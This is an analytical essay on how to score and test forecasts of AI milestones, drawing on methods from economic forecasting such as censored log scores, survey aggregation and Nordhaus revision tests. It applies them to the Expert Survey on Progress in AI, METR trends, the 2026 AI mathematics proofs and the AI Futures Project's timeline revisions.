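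Suppose one forecaster gave a 20% chance that a milestone would arrive by now and another gave 1%. It hasn't arrived. They gave that outcome probabilities of 80% and 99%, so the evidence favours the more sceptical forecaster by a ratio of 0.99/0.80, or 1.24. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now put about 55% on the sceptic. If the milestone had arrived, the ratio would have been 20 to 1 in favour of the other forecaster. About 14 independent milestones with the same forecasts would have to fail to arrive to favour the sceptic as strongly as one arrival would favour the other forecaster.

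Statisticians call an unfinished observation like this *censored*, and medical researchers use the same method for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. If *F*(*t*) is the forecaster's probability of arrival by time *t*, and *f* is the corresponding density, the logarithmic score is

- ln *f*(*T*) if the milestone arrived at time *T*;
- ln[1 − *F*(*t*)] if it had not arrived by the grading date *t*.

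The grader adds up the scores for every milestone the forecaster gave a distribution for. If the grader knows only that a milestone arrived before *t*, the score is ln *F*(*t*). The formula also covers forecasters who think a milestone may never arrive, since 1 − *F*(*t*) includes that possibility.

This removes the early-resolution effect that Lehmann demonstrated. In the earlier example of 1,000 events with a 50% chance of happening within two years, the censored score counts the 707 still pending after one year as well as the 293 that have happened, and its average is

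0.293 ln *F*(1) + 0.707 ln[1 − *F*(1)],

which is highest when *F*(1) is 29.3%, the correct probability.

The same idea works for the other measures. A milestone that hasn't arrived has a *z* between *F*(*t*) and 1. The sum in the CRPS for dates can stop at the grading date, so a forecaster loses points only for probability placed on dates that have passed.

The method requires the forecaster's probability for the period so far, which can't be worked out from a median date alone. The AI researchers who expected a famous open mathematics problem to be solved around 2054 gave their answers in December 2024, 21 months before the apparent solution. If they thought the chance was the same every month, a 30-year median implies about a 4% chance within 21 months. If they thought the chance started near zero and rose, as in a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 2, the same median implies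 about 0.5%. The first assumption makes the event nearly nine times as likely as the second.

### Turning three answers into a distribution

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which questioned researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, asks each respondent for three points on a probability distribution. Half of the respondents give the years by which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The others give probabilities for three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. The survey then fits a gamma distribution to each person's answers and averages the resulting probabilities for each year.

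Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reworked the 2023 answers to see how much these steps matter. A gamma distribution has two parameters, so it generally can't pass through three points. The original method chose the curve with the smallest squared error in probability, which sometimes matched two answers and ignored the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. A squared error treats that as a small difference, although the odds are hundreds of times higher. Fitting with a logarithmic loss,

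−Σ [*p*ᵢ ln *p̂*ᵢ + (1 − *p*ᵢ) ln(1 − *p̂*ᵢ)],

where *p*ᵢ is the respondent's probability and *p̂*ᵢ the curve's, avoids the worst cases. Adamczewski also used flexible curves, based on a proprietary method of his own, that pass through all three points. Neither change made much difference to the combined result.

The method of averaging matters much more. The mean probability starts above the median, because a minority of respondents expect early arrival, and later falls below it, because another minority stays doubtful. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities gives useless results. When respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10% chance that all occupations were automated, the median was 40 years but the mean was 508,000, because a few people gave enormous numbers.

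Adamczewski considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is about 5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 1%. The method did not work for this survey because, in nearly every year, some fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and one such curve forces the average to that extreme.

The wording of the question matters at least as much. The survey asked some people when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when they could do every *occupation*. These should arrive at roughly the same time, but the answers were decades apart:

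| Question | Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations | Gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined | Flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski prefers the combined version but has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. Respondents' forecasts were also later when the survey fixed the years and asked for probabilities than when it fixed the probabilities and asked for years. A single curve hides this difference and the disagreement among respondents, the middle half of whom gave between a 1% and a 60% chance of automation by 2048.

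A grader could avoid most of these choices by scoring the raw answers. In the fixed-years half of the survey, respondents gave the chance of arrival within ten years, which a grader can score in 2033 without fitting a curve. The way of combining the answers still affects the logarithmic score:

| Answers for 2033 | Probability | Score if it hasn't arrived | Score if it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, median | 10% | −0.11 | −2.30 |
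| Tasks, mean | 18.3% | −0.20 | −1.70 |
| Occupations, median | 0% | 0 | −∞ |
| Occupations, mean | 6.0% | −0.06 | −2.81 |

Under the logarithmic score, the median answer for occupations would get either a perfect score or an infinite penalty. Scoring each respondent separately with the Brier score avoids the infinite penalty and shows how many people were overconfident. The survey would have to ask about shorter periods for its forecasts to be graded sooner. If it had asked in 2023 for the chance of arrival within two years, those answers could be scored by now.

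## Missed recessions and missed accelerations

Error averages, scores and calibration checks pool many forecasts, most of them for ordinary years. A forecaster can have a good average and still fail in the few years when a warning would have helped most. Economists have studied this problem in forecasts of recessions and, more recently, of the 2021 and 2022 inflation. In AI, the equivalent of a recession or a surge in inflation is a change in the speed of progress.

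### How late forecasters see recessions

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 with actual growth. It counts a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which gives 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years. The table shows how the average Consensus Economics forecast changed as those recessions approached.

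| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen (of 153) | False alarms (in 1,153 other years) | Mean error in recession years (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | +5.85 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | +4.82 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | +2.01 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | +0.41 |

In April of the year before each recession, the consensus forecast was for output to fall in only 5 of the 153 cases, and none of the five came before the 2008 financial crisis. Forecasters then revised their predictions in the right direction, but too slowly. In October of the recession year, they still expected growth in 35 cases. The IMF's forecasts were nearly identical.

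A crude average hides all this. The earliest of these forecasts correctly predicted whether output would rise or fall 88.1% of the time, slightly below the 88.3% that someone would have scored by predicting growth for every country in every year.

The mean error can also hide the failure. *Systematic Errors in Growth Expectations over the Business Cycle* (Dovern and Jannsen, 2017) describes earlier research finding that the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts were too high in recessions and too low in expansions. These errors offset each other over the whole cycle, so an ordinary bias test detects little bias.

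### The inflation surge of 2021 and 2022

In December 2020 the median member of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee projected core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, of 1.8% for 2021 and 1.9% for 2022. According to the Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025), the outcomes were 4.5% and 4.7%, so the projections were too low by 2.7 and 2.8 points. These errors were about three times the typical past errors for consumer prices in the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2021), which were 0.9 points for the next year and 1.0 for the year after.

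A year later the committee was still far off. In the December 2021 *Summary of Economic Projections*, its median projection for 2022 was 2.7%, and the highest from any participant was 3.2%. Yet all 18 participants judged uncertainty higher than usual, and 15 thought inflation was more likely to come in above their projections than below them. The committee asks participants for the outcome they consider most likely, so a participant can see a serious risk without changing their projection.

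The average error again depends on the period. The Chicago Fed calculates that the committee's next-year projections had a mean absolute error of 0.28 points when made between 2011 and 2019, and 1.39 points when made between 2020 and 2023. The error for the whole period was 0.64 points, which isn't typical of either part. Professional forecasters did about as badly as the committee.

The miss was worldwide. Koch and Noureldin (2023), in *How We Missed the Inflation Surge*, found that the IMF's January inflation forecasts were on average about 0.1 points too high from 2010 to 2019, 1.7 points too low in 2021 and 3.2 points too low in 2022. The 2022 error is measured against the IMF's October forecast because many countries had not yet published their inflation figures. Buiter and Rahbari (2024) argue that forecasts have not obviously got worse, because inflation was 1.3 times larger in 2021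 and 2.5 times larger in 2022. But the IMF's typical errors were 2.5 and 5 times larger, so they grew about twice as much as inflation did.

### Why forecasters miss turning points

An and colleagues suggest three kinds of explanation. Forecasters may lack information, because data arrive late, models are unreliable or the causes are unpredictable. They may be reluctant to predict a rare event, because a false alarm could hurt their reputation more than a correct call would help it. Or they may revise their earlier views too slowly.

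Booms help to separate these explanations, because the embarrassment of wrongly predicting a recession wouldn't lead forecasters to miss a boom. Yet they missed booms too, and their growth forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low in December of the boom year. An and colleagues take this as some support for the first explanation, in particular the idea that economic models can't generate large departures from a steady state. But slow revision of forecasts would produce the same pattern. Unforeseeable financial crises don't seem to be the main reason forecasters miss recessions, because excluding recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis barely changed the results.

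For inflation, Koch and Noureldin point to four causes that became clear afterwards: demand recovered faster than expected, supply chains clogged up, households switched spending from services to goods, and labour markets were tight. Forecasters also underestimated 2021 core inflation by more in advanced economies that had announced larger pandemic spending packages in 2020. This result depends on Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, so it is only a hint that forecasters neglected information they already had.

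Forecasters miss recessions partly because they are asked for a single number. An economist who sees a 30% chance of a recession will still, reasonably, forecast growth as the most likely outcome. Only 12% of country-years were recessions, so even a well-informed forecaster will rarely think a recession more likely than not a year ahead. Questions that ask for probabilities, such as those in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, can show concern about a recession that is missing from a point forecast.

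### Shifts in the average

Michael Clements and David Hendry (2010) have a more specific account of why models fail. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, they argue that the "key culprit" is an unexpected shift in the average of the thing being forecast.

Every model leaves something out. If the missing influence averages zero, the forecasts are noisier than they could be, but they are unbiased and about as accurate as the model's past fit suggested. If that average shifts, the forecasts keep returning to the old average, and the errors have the same sign until someone changes the model.

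Clements and Hendry study two remedies. One is to add the model's latest shortfall to its next forecast. The other is to forecast changes instead of levels, so that each forecast starts from the latest outcome instead of the old average. Suppose a model has always predicted inflation of 2%, and inflation then jumps to 5%. The shortfall is 3 points, so the corrected forecast for the following year is 2 + 3 = 5%. Forecasting "no change" also gives 5%. Whether this helps depends on whether the jump lasts:

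| Year | Lasting shift: inflation | Model's error | Corrected error | One-year spike: inflation | Model's error | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 | 0 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | −3 | −3 | 5% | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 5% | −3 | 0 | 2% | 0 | +3 |
| 4 | 5% | −3 | 0 | 2% | 0 | 0 |

A forecast corrected for last year's error misses the jump just as badly as the original. It recovers at once if the shift lasts, but makes an extra mistake if the jump was a one-off. In a stable period with independent surprises, the correction doubles the expected squared error. Clements and Hendry (1996) describe how such corrections reduce bias but increase variance. In British forecasts from the 2008 recession, corrected models avoided the systematic misses that standard models made on growth, but corrections brought no benefit for unemployment, which the standard models forecast well.

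### The acceleration in AI

For a quantity that compounds, such as a METR time horizon, the average that can shift is the growth rate. METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from seven months in March 2025 to 3.6 months in November 2026, which means measured progress was nearly twice as fast. METR's tasks also changed between the two estimates, which may explain part of the difference.

In early 2025, it was unclear whether the old or the new trend would hold, and Todd often forecast halfway between them. He also thinks in retrospect that the forecasts gave too little weight to a further speed-up.

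Splitting the difference was a reasonable response to the uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster thinks that doubling times of seven months and four months are equally likely to hold for the next 20 months. The slower trend gives 2.9 doublings and the faster one 5. The halfway forecast, 3.9, will be wrong by about 1.1 doublings either way, roughly a factor of two. Backing one trend gives either no error or an error of 2.1 doublings, and its expected squared error is twice that of the halfway forecast. A grader shouldn't treat the halfway forecast as bad judgement. A narrow range around 3.9 would be a mistake, though, because neither trend leads there.

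By 2026 forecasters had less excuse for staying near the old trend. That spring, the forecasts of LEAP's experts still implied a doubling about every seven months, and adjusting for recent errors would have raised them. Because the latest measurement may be the least certain, as it was in March, using the average growth rate over the past year is safer than relying on the newest model.

### The mathematics forecasts

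Mathematics is the clearest case of a missed acceleration. The usual benchmark is the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, only one of which people had solved before AI began to contribute. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, AI researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to solve such a problem in 27 years, or about 2050. In the December 2024 survey, the median was about 2054, so the expected date moved later while progress was speeding up.

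In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems, which concerns the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid motion. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Todd cautioned in October that validating the Navier-Stokes result could take years, but whether AI has reached the milestone no longer depends on that validation.

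| Forecast | What AI had to do | Central answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Solve a problem of this kind | About 2050 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Solve a problem of this kind | About 2054 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | Solve one, or substantially help to | 60% chance by 2040 |
| Todd | Solve one | 7% chance by December 2027 |
| Outcome | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI | November 2026 |

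The December 2024 median forecast was about 28 years too late. One early success among many milestones would be weak evidence of bias, but Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

The LEAP experts did much better. If their 60% probability was spread evenly over the 15 years to 2040, it implied about a 6% chance each year, so most of them were still surprised by how soon it happened. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* shows that the panel also gave probabilities for 2027 and 2030, which will test its timing better than the 2040 figure.

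Missing information explains only part of the surprise. Panelists with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind, who said the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. The problem was Navier-Stokes, and a rival company solved it 20 months later. Panelists with low forecasts mostly didn't mention the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. Todd had a more substantial reason for doubt. Benchmark problems have known answers, and Todd expected a larger gap between solving them and having new ideas.

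Even late evidence was easy to misread. In August 2026, Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

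Some forecasts may stay open despite the proofs. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median of 17 forecasts was December 2035. The question requires that an AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result. Alpöge guided Claude for part of the work, so the Riemann proof may not count.

### One wrong growth rate

A forecaster can also start with the wrong growth rate. In 2020 Cotra published Bio Anchors, an influential model of when AGI would arrive. It used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation training such a system would take, and then estimated how quickly developers would have that much. Its forecast centred on the 2050s.

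Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of the model held up. The biggest error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for the same result. Growth in *effective compute* is algorithmic progress multiplied by growth in physical computation. The model's figure for physical growth below is derived from its other two rates.

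| Growth per year | Model | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Physical computation | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap. The model required growth of roughly twelve orders of magnitude, which takes about 22 years at 3.6 times a year and 12 years at 10.7 times a year. When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

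Cotra had relied mainly on one study of the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system. That amount had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement per year, and Cotra chose a slower rate because narrow tasks might exaggerate progress. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like this. Cotra had acknowledged that this part of the model got the least research. But the model used a single value for the rate instead of a range, which helped make it overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecasts.

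Nobody can yet grade a forecast of when AGI will arrive, but anyone could have checked its assumed growth rate every year. Clements and Hendry distinguish a change in a variable's average from a model's wrong estimate of that average. Both produce errors in the same direction each year, so comparing assumed with measured growth would reveal either problem long before the forecast date.

### Scoring breaks without hindsight

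A grader should score breaks separately, because ordinary years dominate the overall score, but should never publish the break score alone. Suppose growth is 3% in nine years out of ten and −2% in the tenth, and nobody can tell in advance which year will be bad. One forecaster always predicts the average, 2.5%, and another always predicts −2%. The second gets the better score on breaks, but is off by five percentage points in every ordinary year.

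| Constant forecast | Mean squared error, recessions only | Mean squared error, all years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 20.25 | 2.25 |
| −2% | 0 | 22.5 |

The pessimist has a perfect record in recessions but a mean squared error ten times as large overall. Someone who has predicted an imminent leap in AI every year would look just as good if the grader examined only the years since 2024. Households beat professional forecasters during the inflation surge, but they always tend to expect higher inflation, so their success may have come from that habit. The Chicago Fed found that their advantage in 2020–24 remained after allowing for it.

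The grader also has to avoid choosing the breaks after seeing the errors. An and colleagues define a recession as a year in which output falls, which leaves no room for choice. For AI, the organisers could announce before the year starts that it will count as a break if METR time horizons grow at least 1.5 times as fast as a named published trend. They have to name the trend because, as Clements and Hendry point out, whether a break has occurred depends partly on the forecasting model. Someone who expected AI progress to keep speeding up wouldn't have seen a break in 2024.

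Milestones work the same way if graders fix the list early. Yudkowsky argues that the Riemann hypothesis had been the most commonly named warning sign of dangerously advanced AI for three decades, so nobody can say that graders picked it because AI solved it.

Better still, a survey could ask for the probability of a break as defined, and score every answer, including those for years without one. For full distributions, Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan proposed a weighted version of the CRPS in 2011:

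∫ *w*(*x*) [*F*(*x*) − 1(*x* ≥ *y*)]² d*x*.

The grader sets the weight *w*(*x*) in advance, for instance to 1 for growth above the threshold and 0 below it. The score then focuses on how well forecasters judged the chance of unusually fast progress. It still counts the years when progress was slow, so forecasters can't expect to gain by always predicting an acceleration.

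## Checking revisions before the outcome is known

Most AGI forecasts can't be graded against outcomes for years. But when forecasters repeatedly change their dates, those changes are evidence of how well they use new information. Economists test this by comparing successive forecasts of the same event, which they can do before the outcome is known.

### Nordhaus's test

Suppose an economist forecasts in March that output will grow by 2% next year, but expects to cut it to 1.5% in June. The economist already believes the lower figure and should have published it in March. A good forecast changes only in response to news, which is by definition a surprise, so past information shouldn't predict the change.

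Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this idea into a test. If *F*ₜ is the forecast made at time *t*, the revision is *r*ₜ = *F*ₜ − *F*ₜ₋₁, and the grader regresses each revision on the one before:

*r*ₜ = *a* + *λr*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ

If *λ* is zero, the forecasts are *weakly efficient*, meaning that past revisions don't help to predict the next one. If *λ* is positive, the forecaster moves too slowly. With *λ* = 0.5, a cut of 0.4 points leads on average to another of 0.2, then 0.1, and so on, for a total of 0.8, so the first cut was half as large as the news justified. If *λ* is negative, the forecaster overshoots and then takes part of the change back.

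Nordhaus ran 51 such tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of them, successive revisions were positively correlated.

*Information Rigidities* (Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues, 2014) applied the test to Consensus Economics forecasts of annual growth in 36 countries. For the average forecast, *λ* was about 0.5 in both rich and emerging economies. The paper measured revisions over three months, because some panelists update only once a quarter and monthly revisions would include many zeros. It compared each revision with one from an earlier, non-overlapping three-month period, because revisions over overlapping periods would reflect some of the same news and so look correlated. The test uses no outcomes, so there was no need to choose a vintage of GDP.

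One episode can still distort the result. Dovern and colleagues left out the December 2008 forecasts for 2009, which were made after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Including them would have pushed *λ* above 1 at one forecast horizon in rich countries, a value that no theory of slow updating allows.

### Errors that follow revisions

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko asked a related question about the consensus: when it moves, does it move far enough? Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, fitted

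outcome − consensus forecast = *c* + *β* × (latest revision of the consensus) + *u*.

The left side is the forecast error with its sign reversed, so a positive *β* means that the consensus moved too little. For the SPF's inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, *β* was 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. When the panel raised its forecast by one point, inflation was on average another 1.23 points above the new forecast. This version of the test needs outcomes, so nobody can run it on AGI dates yet.

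Coibion and Gorodnichenko convert *β* into a measure of *information rigidity*, *β*/(1 + *β*), which is 0.55 here. Under their first interpretation, 55% of forecasters learn nothing new in a given quarter, and the average forecaster updates every six to seven months. Under their second, all forecasters update constantly, but their signals are unreliable, so they sensibly give new information less than half the weight. Dovern and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of panelists changed their forecasts within any three months, which favours the second interpretation.

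A third possibility is that forecasters deliberately revise less than their information warrants, because clients distrust someone who keeps changing their mind. In a simple model of this motive, *β* measures how much the forecaster dislikes making revisions. Coibion and Gorodnichenko doubt that this motive explains much, because they found similar results for consumers and for inflation expectations drawn from financial markets, where there is no such reputation to protect.

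Forecasters update more slowly at some times than at others. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, which every forecaster noticed at once, professional forecasts showed no important rigidity. Rigidity also fell a few quarters into recessions.

The practical value of the result is uncertain. *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma, 2020) found that revisions no longer helped predict errors in the consensus forecast when the prediction used only data available at the time. The pattern in past data may be real, but a forecaster could not have relied on it to do better.

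### A slow consensus of jumpy forecasters

Individual forecasters often have the opposite fault and revise too far. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the error-on-revision regression on 22 series from the SPF and Blue Chip. The coefficient for the consensus was positive in 17 series, significantly so in nine. For individuals, it was negative in 14 series, significantly so in eight, which means that when they raised a forecast, the outcome tended to fall short of it.

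Both results can hold because forecasters see different news. Suppose next year's growth depends on four unrelated pieces of news, each worth half a point, and each of four forecasters learns of a different one. Each forecaster overreacts, revising by 0.75 points instead of 0.5. But the other three don't revise, so each piece of news moves the consensus by about 0.19 points when it should have moved it by 0.5. The consensus catches up only as the others hear the news.

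Recording errors can also look like overreaction. If a panelist mistypes a forecast 0.2 points too high, the revision is 0.2 too large and the outcome falls short of the forecast by an extra 0.2. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this using revisions of forecasts for a different quarter, and individuals still appeared to overreact.

The evidence on individuals isn't unanimous, though. Dovern and colleagues found that individuals' growth revisions were positively correlated, with a *λ* of about 0.2, half the figure for the average forecast. Bordalo and colleagues also found underreaction in individuals' forecasts of unemployment and short-term interest rates. A grader should therefore test each AI forecaster as well as the average, and shouldn't assume that individuals are slow to revise just because the consensus is.

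### When the forecast is a date

Economists mostly forecast a quantity for a fixed period, such as growth in 2027. Many AI forecasts instead give the date of an event that hasn't happened, and even a rational forecaster may keep moving that date later.

Suppose the chance of AGI is the same every year and the expected wait is 20 years. The chance of arrival in the next year is 1 − e^(−1/20), or 4.9%. If AGI doesn't arrive, the expected wait is still 20 years, so the expected date moves back by one year. If it does arrive, the date jumps forward by about 19.5 years on average. The two possibilities balance:

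| In the next year | Chance | Change in expected date | Change in median date | Change in probability of arrival by a fixed date, now ten years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI doesn't arrive | 95.1% | +1 year | +1 year | −3.1 points |
| AGI arrives | 4.9% | −19.5 years | −13.4 years | +60.7 points |
| Average | | 0 | +0.3 years | 0 |

Until AGI arrives, a grader sees only the first row. A test of whether the revisions average zero would make this forecaster look biased, even though every revision was correct. The complaint that AGI is always 20 years away is therefore weak evidence of bad forecasting, at least over a few years. After 40 years it would be better evidence, because the chance of waiting that long would have been only 14% if the forecasts were correct.

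A forecaster's average expected revision should be zero, counting the rare large ones, but the direction of the next revision can still be predictable. The forecaster in this example is 95% sure that the next revision will be to a later date. This contradicts a common rule of thumb, which FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) states as "Good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update." Growth forecasts follow the same pattern, because recessions cause less frequent but larger revisions.

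Revisions to the median date don't cancel out even on average. In the example, the median drifts later by 0.3 years per year, because the median wait is only 13.9 years and an early arrival therefore moves the median by less than it moves the mean. The median can also jump on very little news. Suppose a forecaster gives a 51% chance that AGI arrives around 2030 and a 49% chance that it arrives around 2060. If the probabilities swap, the median moves from 2030 to 2060, while the mean moves by about seven months. Yet most AI forecasters report medians, partly because the mean depends heavily on the distant tail and doesn't exist for someone who thinks AGI may never arrive.

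A survey can avoid these problems by asking for the probability of arrival by a fixed date. That probability should change only in response to news, and the absence of AGI so far counts as news. If forecasters report only medians, the grader can keep the constant *a* in Nordhaus's regression, which absorbs a steady drift in the medians. The drift won't be exactly steady, though, and it is smaller for someone who expects the yearly chance of arrival to rise.

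### Revisions by the AI Futures Project

One of the fullest records of changing AGI dates is AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It lists the median dates of two of the scenario's authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, back to 2018 and 2021. These are Lifland's, with the last row from Kokotajlo and colleagues, who said in April 2026 that both medians had moved about a year and a half earlier:

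| Date of forecast | Lifland's median for AGI | Revision (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | |
| July 2022 | 2050 | −10 |
| January 2024 | 2038 | −12 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | −3 |
| December 2024 | 2032 | −3 |
| April 2025 | 2031 | −1 |
| July 2025 | 2033 | +2 |
| November 2025 | 2035 | +2 |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | −0.5 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | −1.5 |

(A bare year counts as the middle of that year, as in the group's own chart.)

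I wouldn't conclude anything about Lifland's efficiency from these nine revisions. They give eight pairs of consecutive revisions, and in six of those the second revision went in the same direction as the first. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, six or more pairs would match 14% of the time. Nordhaus's regression gives *λ* = 0.61, which would suggest slow updating, and a *t* of 2.5, just past the 5% threshold of 2.45 for eight pairs. Without the first pair, *λ* falls to 0.28 and *t* to 1.9, short of the threshold of 2.57. The revisions are also unevenly spaced, and the 2021 figure was for "transformative AI", a related but different milestone.

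Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. It then moved later four times in a row, reaching December 2030 by January 2026, before moving to an earlier date in April. The four consecutive moves could reflect updating too slowly or a run of evidence against early dates. Greenblatt described some of that evidence in August 2025. There had been reasonable arguments that AI would reach a 50% METR time horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two. Progress was somewhat faster than its historical rate but slower than those arguments had suggested, so moving the dates later was reasonable.

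The reasons for a revision matter more than its direction, because not every revision responds to news. In July 2025 Lifland moved the date later, partly because of corrections to the group's own model. A forecaster who fixes a mistake could in principle have found it earlier, so by Nordhaus's standard that part of the revision counts against them. In early 2026 the group cut its estimates of the METR doubling time after METR's new set of tasks gave a faster trend, and the new estimates are close to that trend. The group responded promptly, although part of the news was a change in the test.

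The April revision also changed the standard an AI had to meet. Kokotajlo's median for the *Automated Coder*, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, lowered the 80% METR time horizon required for such a system from three years to one. At one doubling every four months, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

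The result of the test depends on the interval between the forecasts the grader compares. In the second half of 2025, both forecasters' dates kept moving later from one forecast to the next, which suggests slow updating. From year to year, the dates moved earlier in 2024 (for Lifland), later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, which suggests overreaction. A grader should choose the interval before looking at the data, ideally one that matches the forecaster's publishing schedule. The group now tries to publish quarterly.

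In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts again. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, the whole group thought it likely to arrive in 2027. It is hard to call a revision of a year or more within three months slow. But this milestone isn't the Automated Coder or AGI, and the wording of the condition on the forecasts had also changed, so the grader can't simply add the revision to the table.

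Comparing unlike figures can also make a revision look larger than it was. News coverage in January 2026 compared the scenario's most likely year, 2027, with Kokotajlo's new median of December 2030, which suggests a delay of about three and a half years. Kokotajlo's previous median was 2028, so it had moved by about two and a half years. Headlines about an expert who "delays" the date of doom also give named forecasters a reason to revise less often than they should, as in the model of forecasters who dislike changing their story.

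### A crowd moving together

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compiled data on how 15 forecasters changed their dates, including Metaculus's community and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, only Todd moved earlier, while Kokotajlo, Lifland, the Metaculus community and Amodei were among those who moved later. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

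This is the same pattern as in the AI Futures record, but these aren't 15 independent confirmations, because the forecasters read the same benchmark results and one another's posts. Economists rarely agree so completely on which way to revise. In the surveys that Bordalo and colleagues studied, 80% or more of panelists revised in the same direction in only 10% to 46% of quarters, depending on the series.

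The four-forecaster example suggests how to interpret this agreement. A consensus lags when its members see different news, so when almost everyone sees the same news, the lag should be small and averaging won't remove any overreaction. The shift to later dates in 2025 and back to earlier ones in 2026 would fit that. It would be equally consistent with progress that disappointed in the first year but not the second, and nobody can yet say which dates were closer to correct.

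FutureSearch also admits that its shared definition of AGI is a stretch for some of the forecasters. It rounds the date each forecast was made to one of four dates, so a revision from January 2026 may appear as one from late 2025. Both choices are reasonable for a chart, but they could easily change the sign of a correlation between successive revisions.

The researcher surveys have a bigger version of the same problem. In the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047. It moved 13 years earlier, although a year without the event should, if anything, have pushed it slightly later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, so the change may reflect substantial news rather than researchers having been much too slow to notice progress.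 The surveys also questioned different samples of researchers, so some of the change may come from who answered. And 13 years is small beside the gap of more than 60 years between the 2023 answers about "tasks" and "occupations". Even with the 2016 survey, there are only two revisions, and therefore one pair.

### LEAP's repeated question

LEAP avoids most of these faults because it put the same question to many of the same people. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how important AI will be by 2040 on the *Technological Richter Scale*, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists gave a probability for each level, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated each person's expected level. Among people who answered both times, the averages were:

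| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

This forecast suits Nordhaus's test better than any forecast of an AGI date. The question has a fixed year and the expected level is a mean, so the forecast should change only in response to news. The test never uses the outcome, so it doesn't matter that people may still disagree in 2040 about whether AI is more like electricity or agriculture.

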